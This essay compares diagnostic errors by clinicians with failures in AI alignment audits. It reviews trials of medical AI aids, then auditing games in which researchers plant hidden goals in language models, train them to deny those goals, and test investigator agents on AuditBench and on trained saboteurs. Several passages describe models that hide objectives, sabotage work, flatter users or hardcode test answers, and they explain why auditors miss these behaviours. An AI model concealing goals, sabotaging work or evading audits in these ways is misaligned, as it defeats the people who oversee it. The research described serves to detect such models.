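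| Cusacovich and colleagues | 62.3% | 74.6% |

The AI system in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored 90% alone, again higher than the clinicians who worked with it. The trials used different cases and scoring, so these figures do not show which system works best. The comparison group in Everett's trial could use conventional references, but the family physicians in the Spanish comparison group had no outside help, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a normal clinic. The Spanish researchers' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

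Some advice doesn't help, and a longer list isn't necessarily better. In an April 2026 radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians' accuracy was 2.5 points higher with a model's differential diagnosis (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 9.0) and 5.0 points higher with its standard answer (−1.8 to 11.8). Either gain could be due to chance. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

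### Wrong suggestions

A model that supplies a missing alternative can also supply a wrong one. Bentegeac and colleagues report that only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the clinician saw an incorrect suggestion. But the 69 seem to include every initially correct answer in the AI group, and the model probably agreed with many of them. In those cases the clinician saw no wrong suggestion, so the trial provides little evidence of how well clinicians resist them.

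Cusacovich and colleagues made a more informative comparison by also running their assistant in the background for doctors who couldn't see it. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same features of a case misled both doctor and model. Only the difference of about 17 percentage points can be attributed to seeing the assistant's suggestions, and even that could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19).

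A second opinion helps most when its mistakes differ from the doctor's. If a model also misses anaemia in patients who appear to have heart failure, consulting it will only make the doctor more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice had a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and rating an image differs from diagnosing a whole case, so these figures may not apply to language models. The experiment does show that wrong advice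 can lead experienced doctors to misjudge images they would otherwise have rated correctly.

### Language models that diagnose too early

Language models can themselves settle on a diagnosis too soon. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical questions and gave the questions to five leading models. The models still chose one of the remaining answers 55% to 81% of the time. Instructions that emphasised safety reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The test covers only part of what premature closure means for clinicians, because a model can pick a wrong option after considering all of them. The multiple-choice format also implies that one of the options is right.

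Experiments that reveal a case in stages are closer to a real consultation. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), models worked through psychiatric cases and could ask for clarification. Unless the instructions said they could withhold a diagnosis, the models made the vast majority of their diagnoses before they had what experts judged to be enough information. Telling them made early diagnoses much less common, but they then left many cases undiagnosed. Like the students who looked for a second disease in patients who had only one, the models had trouble telling when to keep looking.

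*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia, without requesting any laboratory tests. The diagnosis was a plausible explanation for the emergency, and the treatment plan for the infection was reasonable, but the model never looked for an underlying disease and missed the patient's acute leukaemia.

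Researchers can also run an experiment on a model that would be impossible with a doctor. They can return to the moment when it made a diagnosis, show it more evidence, and see whether waiting would have helped. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reports this experiment. Among cases where a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early, it ranked the right one first in 49.2% to 78.4% once it had seen enough evidence, depending on the model. Stopping early therefore seems to have caused many of these errors.

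This evidence is more direct than any from the experiments with doctors, but it has limits. The researchers had the models score a set of candidate diagnoses, which may be easier than producing the right one unaided. They also left out each model's original diagnosis when showing it the extra evidence. A model that could see its earlier answer might have kept it, so the experiment shows the harm of stopping early but not whether a model would revise a diagnosis it had committed to.

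There is less evidence on revision. *Information-seeking failures* describes a smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B, that repeated its earlier diagnosis of a lymphoma without using new data or requesting the genetic test needed to classify it precisely. One example can't show how often this happens, and the repeated diagnosis was incomplete rather than contradicted. A better test would first give a model evidence for a wrong diagnosis, have it commit to that diagnosis, and then reveal findings that clearly favour another disease. Running the same cases without the early commitment would show how much the commitment affected the final diagnosis.

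### What would show a benefit to patients

The largest of these trials with real patients found no clear benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities, where 103 clinical officers (trained clinicians who are not doctors) used medical records with or without help from a language model. They enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment, the estimated odds of failure were lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval, from 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, which would mean no difference between the groups.

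This result doesn't show that the model failed to improve diagnosis. Many patients recover whatever diagnosis they receive, and a missed cancer may not cause trouble within two weeks. Suppose that clinicians misdiagnose 10% of patients and that outside suggestions reduce this to 8%. If treatment fails in one extra patient for every ten misdiagnoses, the suggestions would lower a 2.0% failure rate only to 1.8%. A trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but only about 3,200 if it measured diagnostic error instead. Both figures would be higher in practice, because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes.

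A convincing trial of AI suggestions would follow patients long enough to establish what they had. Assessors would judge each diagnosis without knowing whether the clinician had received suggestions, since they might otherwise judge the AI group more leniently. They would also have to count unnecessary tests, false alarms and correct diagnoses that clinicians abandoned. The trial could also test whether timing matters by showing some clinicians the suggestions before they question the patient and others the same suggestions only after they record a diagnosis. The researchers would have to generate both lists from the information available at the start, so that the late list did not benefit from a fuller history.

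## What audits of models with planted goals have shown

In an auditing game, researchers plant a goal or behaviour in a model and see whether auditors find it. They therefore know the right answer from the start, whereas researchers who test a diagnostic aid may have to follow patients for months to find out what was wrong with them. AI systems that audit by themselves often fail at these games. Some seem to have stuck to an early idea, but others never tried a prompt that would have revealed the planted behaviour, or misread evidence they already had.

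### How an auditing game works

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an early auditing game that later researchers have built on (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They planted a goal by training a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Reward models score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers that score well. A flaw might be a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.

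In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They first trained it on invented documents that described about fifty flaws in reward models. Next, they had it answer each of many questions several times, and trained it to prefer the answers that exploited the most flaws. Finally, they used an automated questioner to try to make the model reveal its goal, and trained the model to prefer replies that revealed nothing about it.

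The final step greatly reduced what an auditor could learn by asking. Confessions almost disappeared, even when the questioner already knew the secret. In one conversation, the questioner asked why an answer had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before the final step, the model's reply attributed this to flaws in reward models. Afterwards, the model replied that it simply found using both helpful.

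An auditor therefore has to start from odd behaviour. Suppose she asks about photosynthesis and the model ends its answer by recommending a documentary. Her first hypothesis might be that someone trained it to promote films. That would explain the recommendation, but not why the model also puts chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong and urges people to vote. If she reports the film promotion and stops there, she will miss the underlying cause of all three behaviours.

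She might also find several of these habits and conclude that they are unrelated. The game can test this conclusion because the documents described all the flaws, but the researchers left five out of the later training. A model that had merely picked up habits should exploit only the flaws it had practised on, while one with a general goal should also exploit the other five. The replicated model did exploit those five, and it did so more often after the second stage of training than before it.

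How long an auditor persists with one method can also matter. When Marks and colleagues had their model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the flaws. At that rate, an auditor has an 11% chance of seeing at least one revealing sample in ten, and a 70% chance in a hundred. An auditor who gave up after ten would probably conclude that the method was useless. Having the model continue a description of "the assistant" worked better, with 11.4% of samples revealing something. But Sheshadri and colleagues report that neither method worked on the replicated model, so persistence would not have helped there.

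*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original game found the planted goal. Four teams are too few to show how auditors usually go wrong, and the same people cannot play again because they now know the answer.

### Pooling the work of many agents

An AI system can play the same game repeatedly without remembering the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic published *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the game to an investigator agent, an AI system that conducts audits by itself. The agent could chat with the target model, search that model's training data and use tools that examine its internal workings. It found the planted goal in 13% of runs under what the researchers call realistic conditions. They report that it struggled with fixating on early hypotheses. When they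 ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

Some improvement was likely whatever had caused the failures. If each run has a 13% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − 0.87^n

| Number of runs | Chance that at least one finds the goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 4 | 43% |
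| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 94% |

The pooled agents did about as well as four independent runs would if someone could always recognise the right answer among them. But "many" agents probably means more than four. If each pool had ten, at least one agent should have found the goal about 75% of the time, and the outer agent would have reported it in only a little over half of those cases.

Such a gap can't be explained by the agents all fixating on the same wrong idea. Each run starts from the same state and investigates the same target model, so the runs are independent even if most of them fixate on the same idea. That fixation lowers each run's chance of success, which the 13% already reflects. The runs would become dependent if, for example, the outer agent used the first results to direct later runs. Otherwise, a shortfall must arise when the outer agent combines the findings.

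If six of ten agents report that the model flatters users, three report nothing useful and one reports that the model exploits flaws in reward models, an outer agent that favours the most common answer will choose flattery. To do better, it has to judge the evidence behind each report, and it may have to run further tests. It could also outperform any single agent by combining partial findings, for example if one agent had noticed the chocolate and another had found the documents about reward models. The 42% is the net result of these losses and gains.

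The improvement is weak evidence that fixation caused the failures, because repeated attempts help any unreliable searcher, whether it fixates, overlooks a clue or gets lost. Bricken and colleagues mention that their agents sometimes had trouble keeping track of a long investigation, in ways that a person wouldn't. An agent that has lost track of its later findings might return to its first idea without being fixated on it. To separate these causes, researchers would have to count how often failed agents kept an early hypothesis despite available evidence against it.

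Bricken and colleagues also tested the agent on the same game they used to develop it. They took precautions but acknowledge that the results may not be representative. An agent facing an unfamiliar planted goal might do worse than either figure suggests.

They built another agent that depends less on having the right hypothesis. It holds hundreds of conversations with the target model in parallel and collects any that look worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though in different models, so the result doesn't show that it would have won the first game. It also leaves much of the diagnosis to a person, who has to read the many conversations it collects and decide what they have in common.

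### Tests on 56 models

A single planted goal gives little idea of which failures are typical, so AuditBench uses 56 target models. They cover 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Each behaviour appears in four models, two of which learned it from documents describing it and two from sample conversations showing it. In each pair, one model was trained more strongly than the other not to confess.

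Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as their investigator agent. The agent kept a research log and a list of candidate behaviours. After generating 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to submit ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target model with each set of tools.

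The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The researchers then added other ways of prompting the target model. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target model's answer. In user sampling, the target model writes a message as if it were the user. In text completion, the target model continues ordinary text outside any conversation. The researchers tested each technique once with the agent writing every prompt and once with an automatic generator that could produce up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

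| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the three techniques, with prompts from the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |

The generator also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable prompt writer cannot explain the gains. The difference was in the number and variety of prompts the target model received. On their own, agents tested too little. They never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When they did use a tool, they often tried it only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation.

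Varied prompts helped in auditing the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. This model behaves normally with everyone else, so an agent that never claims to work at Anthropic won't see the behaviour. When the generator had the target model write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work there. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely did so with chat alone. Like a doctor reading a list of possible diseases, the agent usually needed an outside source to suggest the right hypothesis before it could test it.

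Varied prompts helped much less with some target models. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps because text completion resembles those documents. The four groups are equal in size, so the overall figure of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the other two. On the models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

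Running the same agent more often would also help unevenly, because repetition adds little where the agent almost never asks the right question. With chat alone, it found one group's hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, but a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64. These rates average 50%, and four independent runs at 50% would have a 94% chance of at least one success. At the actual rates, four runs would almost always find the concern for animal welfare but would find the hostility to regulation only about 23% of the time, for an average of about 61%.

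These success rates probably understate how much a narrow search hurts an audit, because the agent could submit ten guesses. An agent that had spent nearly its whole investigation on one wrong idea could still succeed if any of the nine others it listed at the end was right. The 35.5% is therefore more comparable to the share of Lambe's students who had the right disease anywhere on their list than to the share who chose it. An auditor who has to tell a company whether to release a model needs to know which of the ten guesses to believe.

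Researchers also cannot tell from the scores whether a failed agent never thought of the planted behaviour or thought of it and dropped it. The agent's research log could help answer this, because it records hypotheses as they arise. For each failed run, researchers could note when the planted behaviour first appeared in the log, what evidence the agent had then, and why the behaviour disappeared. If it never appeared, the agent would need better suggestions of hypotheses, whereas if it appeared and was dropped, the agent would need better ways to compare them.

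### Ideas taken from another tool

In another AuditBench test, agents could read 50 summaries prepared by Petri, an automated auditing tool. Petri uses one model to invent situations for the target model and another to score the resulting conversations. With access to these summaries, the agents' success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%.

The average combines large gains and large losses. Agents with the summaries identified the planted tendency to defer to users, even when users are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 of 64 for agents with chat alone. But they identified the planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for agents with chat alone. Petri's standard instructions mostly create opportunities for serious sabotage, and few of the planted behaviours involve sabotage. The summaries could therefore contain useful clues about some behaviours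 while directing agents' attention away from others.

Agents that read the summaries tested the target model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of the runs with summaries, the agents used their tests to check ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model had a self-preservation goal. Agents without the summaries almost never raised that idea. Text returned by the tools did not count toward the 25,000-token limit, so the length of the summaries alone cannot explain the drop in testing. The agents may have used more of their tokens to discuss what they had read.

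Of all the AuditBench results, this one most resembles anchoring on an early hypothesis. The agents received a set of ideas, tested less for themselves and missed behaviours they would otherwise have found. But they may not have given the ideas too much weight. An agent with good reason to trust Petri would sensibly run fewer tests of its own, and its mistake would then be a false belief about what Petri covers. Researchers could test this by telling some agents that the summaries come mainly from sabotage scenarios. If those agents then tested more widely, misplaced trust would explain much of the problem.

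The target model can also produce misleading evidence. One AuditBench tool changes the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, then shows the agent the altered answer beside the normal one. The altered answers often described faults the model did not have, and agents spent time investigating them. The agents' success rate fell to 22.3%, lower than without the tool.

More capable auditors can also be affected by what researchers give them. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri with two newer auditing models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.5. Each auditor tried to elicit a named behaviour from Grok 4.5 or DeepSeek V4 Flash during coding tasks. One behaviour was reward hacking, here meaning cheating on programming tasks that could not be done honestly. Three judges scored it from 1 to 10.

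Some auditors received the program files of a real software project to make their scenarios more lifelike. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, this reduced the average reward hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one target model and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores were already close to the minimum, so they had little room to fall. Other auditors received records of how the target model had behaved on a related test. The records raised the scores for all four pairs of auditor and target model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

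Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues gave the auditors no records, only the abstract of the paper that introduced the related test. Reading a paragraph about how researchers provoke cheating was apparently enough to change what the auditors tried, so most of the increase probably didn't depend on learning the target model's weaknesses from the records. Neither the records nor the abstract consistently affected the other two behaviours, and the records stopped helping when the researchers framed reward hacking differently.

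These auditors knew which behaviour to look for, and nobody had planted a secret goal, so the experiment cannot show whether newer models still fixate on early hypotheses. It does show that a low score can reflect the auditor's scenarios as much as the target model. An auditor who took 1.3 as a sign of good behaviour might have concluded the opposite without the codebase.

### Clues that agents misread

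Some agents had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. One AuditBench model has a planted tendency to become much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, the tendency to please users by agreeing with or praising them.

A sycophantic model should be enthusiastic when the user wants approval, at any point in the conversation. A model with the planted behaviour should grow more enthusiastic with each exchange, even if the user only wants to convert miles into kilometres. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent thinks sycophancy is nine times as likely as the planted behaviour. It then sees the model's praise increase while a user shows off a poem, which would happen 60% of the time with sycophancy and 90% with the planted behaviour. The odds of sycophancy fall only from 9:1 to 6:1.

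The agent then holds a long conversation about unit conversions, and the enthusiasm rises again. If this would happen 5% of the time with a sycophantic model and 90% of the time with a model planted with growing enthusiasm, the odds of sycophancy fall to 1 to 3, and growing enthusiasm becomes the better explanation, at 75%. If each conversation counts as independent evidence, the agent would need about seven more conversations about poems to shift the odds as far as this one did. An agent that never names growing enthusiasm as a separate possibility has no reason to try a conversation about something like unit conversions.

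With ten guesses, an agent that had considered both explanations could have submitted both without penalty. The agents that failed had therefore either never clearly stated the right explanation or dropped it unnecessarily. They may have chosen the nearest explanation they knew, since sycophancy is a familiar fault in language models and steadily increasing cheerfulness is not. If so, their mistake was much like that of the heart specialists' less experienced colleagues, who gave a common diagnosis because nothing brought the rarer one to mind.

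The agents also made poor use of a more technical clue. One target model pretends to solve impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the expected test answers. A tool that examines the model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents asked the model general questions about puzzles and code, but did not check whether its solutions worked on new inputs. Even with the clue, they still had to think of what might be wrong with the model's handling of such problems. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easier than generating the right one.

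*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes a search that requires a comparison at every step. It starts with prompts ranked by how differently the suspect model processes them from a reference model. A judging model uses the ranking to propose what triggers the hidden behaviour, then writes prompts that contain the suspected trigger and similar prompts that do not. A hypothesis counts as well supported only if the prompts with the trigger score higher and also produce a coherent pattern of behaviour.

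The similar prompts without the trigger would have helped with the enthusiastic model. If the judge's hypothesis was that requests for approval caused the enthusiasm, it would also have to try conversations without such requests, and the enthusiasm would rise in those too. The search calculates the ranking without using the current hypothesis, so the ranking can also reveal leads that the judge had not proposed. But the judge still has to propose the comparison, and a poor choice of prompts could leave two explanations equally plausible.

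Human auditors do not always make such comparisons either. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), participants used a language model to generate tests of another model. When testing a particular hypothesis, they sometimes failed to consider or generate evidence that might disprove it. One participant confirmed a hypothesis by chance while looking for a different fault. This resembles confirmation bias, but people who look only for supporting evidence can still be right, and without a planted behaviour there was no known answer to check the participants' conclusions against.

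### Evidence lost in a summary

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic conducts before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two harmless models for comparison. All five came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with internal company knowledge. The researchers did not train the saboteurs to evade an audit.

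Anthropic's internal version of Petri, acting as the auditing agent, produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32, on average, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

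The agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its own report and average scores. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries and scores for individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of conversations into one report. Suppose an audit produces 2,000 conversations with an average score of 3 out of 10 for bad behaviour. If 20 of them scored 10 instead of 3 because the model deliberately broke things, the average would rise only to 3.07. A reader could easily miss that change but would see the sabotage by reading those 20 conversations.

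The agent failed to bring its findings together. It had not stopped looking too soon, since it had already found and recorded the sabotage. Asking it for more hypotheses would not have helped either, because "sabotage" was already among the things it scored. Bowman succeeded mostly by reading the conversations with the highest scores, including scores for merely bizarre behaviour, a less specific category that led him to many incriminating examples. The outer agent in the earlier auditing game may have lost some correct findings in a similar way.

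Bowman also had an easier question than most auditors. He knew that each model was either a saboteur or harmless, so he did not have to think of the possible goal himself. His success is therefore little evidence of whether he would have found an unexpected one. But his audit of a harmless model is a good example of keeping a question open. He saw the model give a clearly false report while it was supposed to be monitoring another system, looked for more clear examples of sabotage and found none. He still thought there was some chance that the model was a saboteur, but he did not conclude that it was.

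The harmless models made the agent's task unusually hard because they misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. All three saboteurs' average scores would have stood out against those of the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the sabotage was unusually easy to recognise. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect. Reading the worst conversations might not expose such a model, because each one could seem innocent on its own. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance with what it is capable of, and the researchers have not yet seen their automated agents do this well.

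## Which diagnostic failures auditors of model goals should expect

Several goals could lead a model to praise a weak essay, just as several diseases could leave a patient breathless. At least four of the 14 behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted can make a model sound warm: flattering every user, deferring to users who are wrong, trying to make users attached to it, and growing more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. To tell these apart, an auditor needs situations in which they lead to different responses. If she states a false fact, a deferential model should agree with her, while a flatterer could correct her kindly. If she says that she has to leave, a model that seeks her attachment might try to keep her talking.

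### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Some researchers have begun to adapt medical diagnosis to AI models. *Model Medicine* (2026) proposes a vocabulary of signs, a classification of conditions like the one in a doctor's diagnostic manual, and procedures for telling the conditions apart. *M-CARE* (2026) describes 20 cases and classifies them by cause instead of by visible fault. Two models that flatter users could therefore have different conditions if one does so because of its instructions and the other because of its training.

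These catalogues name conditions but don't yet show how common they are. A doctor knows roughly how often breathlessness in a 72-year-old means heart failure, but nobody knows what share of models develop a goal of exploiting reward models, so an auditor's starting odds are little better than a guess. Twenty cases would be too few to show how common each goal is, even if they were a random sample of faulty models. A goal that appeared in none of them could still affect up to about 14% of such models, because a sample of 20 would miss a goal that common 5% of the time.

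Auditors also have few solved cases to learn from, and in nearly all of them researchers planted the goal. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this narrow training may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops diffusely. An auditor who practises only on planted goals could learn to rely on signs that unplanted goals lack. She may also look for a single goal where there is only a collection of habits. A bleeding ulcer exists whether or not anyone finds it, but an odd pattern of behaviour may not always have one goal behind it.

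Most patients want the doctor to find the disease, whereas a model may have learned to conceal its goal. Suppose models with a hidden goal deny having one 98% of the time when asked, and models without one always deny it. A denial then multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by 0.98, so it is almost no evidence against one.

Unlike a doctor with a patient, an auditor can return a model to exactly the same state and repeat a conversation with one detail changed. If the model praises an essay when the user says "I wrote this", she can rerun the conversation many times with "my colleague wrote this" and compare the answers. Reruns make it easy to check a first idea, provided that the auditor thinks of the right detail to change.

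### Whether language models test their own guesses

Language models now conduct many audits themselves, so it matters whether they share the habits that lead clinicians to wrong diagnoses. A puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960 can test this. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guessed "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and become more confident in the wrong rule. Trying 1, 2, 3, which breaks the guessed rule but fits the real one, would expose the mistake.

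In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave similar puzzles to eight language models, three of which played both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In each game, the model saw one triple that fitted several plausible rules. It then had 45 turns, and in each it guessed the rule, proposed a triple and learned whether that triple fitted the actual rule. They counted how often a model proposed triples that did not fit its own guess.

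They also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Under the first, the model had to pick a property of its last triple and propose a new triple with the opposite property. Under the second, it had to find two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't. The results below are for models that reasoned before answering.

| Model | Tests expected to fail, per test expected to succeed | Rule found with ordinary instructions | Rule found when thinking in opposites | Rule found when naming two rules |
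|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.19 | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.32 | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.36 | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 73% | 78% | 78% |

Every model mostly proposed triples that it expected to fit the rule. Wason's participants did the same if their first announced rule was wrong, averaging 0.24 triples they expected not to fit for each one they expected to fit. Those whose first announced rule was right had averaged 1.79.

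Models that tried to disprove their guesses more often also found the rule more often. More capable models might do both, so the effect of the instructions is better evidence that such tests help. The paper's summary reports that the instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, which matches the results for the six models in the table. The models that answered without reasoning found the rule in 19% of games with ordinary instructions, 25% when told to think in opposites and only 13% when told to name two rules. Without reasoning, they may have had no chance to work out how to use the advice.

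The models had other problems besides failing to test their guesses. Qwen3-32B found the rule more often with reasoning than without it (41% against 33%), even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

A test that an auditor expects to confirm her guess can still be useful, depending on whether the guess is too narrow or too broad, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. Suppose she thinks that a model promotes films, when it actually exploits every flaw it knows of in reward models. Her guess is too narrow, and more questions about films will keep confirming it. If she instead thinks that a model praises everyone, when it praises only Anthropic's researchers, her guess is too broad, and any conversation with an ordinary user could refute it. Jhaveri and colleagues used mostly broad rules, for which tests expected to confirm a guess are least informative, so their results may overstate how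 much relying on such tests would hurt an audit.

### Evidence order, dead ends and suggested answers

An early result can also affect what evidence auditors look at next. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this effect in ten models, using 1,000 small fictional worlds. Each world had a question with a known answer and about 19 to 29 short documents. The models searched by keyword and chose which documents to open.

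In one experiment, the first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Listing the document for the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models give that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models instead received the full text of all the evidence at the start, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

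Some models seem to have stopped before reading the evidence that would have corrected them. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 trials, although its three allowed actions were enough to search once and open both documents. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 trials, but it did in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax M2.5, by contrast, opened the right document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them.

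This was a severe test, because an agent that read one document supporting each answer had no obvious reason to prefer either. Choosing the document at the top is a poor way to break the tie, but it is less serious than ignoring strong contrary evidence. Several models declined to choose in most trials.

Xiao and Yu also gave agents a record of ten unsuccessful search steps and compared the effect with that of an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Eight of nine models were less likely to change strategy after the unsuccessful searches. Qwen3-Next changed strategy in 23.5% of those trials, compared with 87% after the irrelevant searches. For the other seven, the rate was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points lower. Describing the record as the agent's own work or someone else's made no detectable difference, although people often persist with a failing plan because they feel responsible for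 it. A lead auditor may therefore gain little by replacing a stuck agent if the new one receives its notes.

In a third experiment, the user suggested an answer and asked the agent to check it. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Sheshadri and colleagues used as their investigator agent, lost 15.2 points.

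The models went wrong at different stages. After a wrong suggestion, GPT-5.6 Luna's searches turned up contrary evidence much less often. The keyword search may explain part of this, because Luna tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries, which retrieved documents containing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 still opened contrary evidence about as often but gave the wrong answer more often. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the models may simply have trusted the user or tried to please them. The models' own hypotheses had smaller and less consistent effects, which suggests that a client's theory could harm an audit more than the agent's own first idea.

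Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis had mixed results. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened contrary documents barely more often. MiniMax M2.5 opened them 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

Kraishan (2026), *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether more reasoning reduces bias, using seven models and 30 written decisions. Each decision had two versions that differed only in a detail that should not have mattered. For anchoring, the detail was a number, and every model's answers shifted towards it, on average by 16% of the answer scale, or 1.6 steps on a scale with 11 options. Reasoning models were not detectably less biased than comparable models without reasoning, and no model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. But no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any item, and GPT-5.1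 averaged at most about 225. The agents in AuditBench had 25,000 tokens for a whole investigation, so the experiment doesn't show what much longer reasoning would do.

Asking the models to restate the numbers in the question reduced anchoring by about a tenth, which could be due to chance. In the same study, all seven models leaned in the opposite direction from people on the decisions meant to provoke confirmation bias, but five such decisions are too few to establish this. The finding doesn't contradict the one by Jhaveri and colleagues, who measured which tests a model chooses rather than how it responds to a written scenario. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so an auditor can't rely on a single score.

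### People who check a model's answers

People usually make the final judgement in an audit, and they may begin by trusting the model too much. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias* with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants gave their own probabilities, then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right. They revised their probabilities, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and revised them again.

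On average the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong and their confidence should have fallen. If research supports right answers 70% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, for example, a careful reader would lose confidence in seven out of ten wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they verified any of the model's claims. An answer can contain many true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion. Some participants may also have initially trusted GPT-4 less than its record justified, so part of the increase may have been a reasonable correction.

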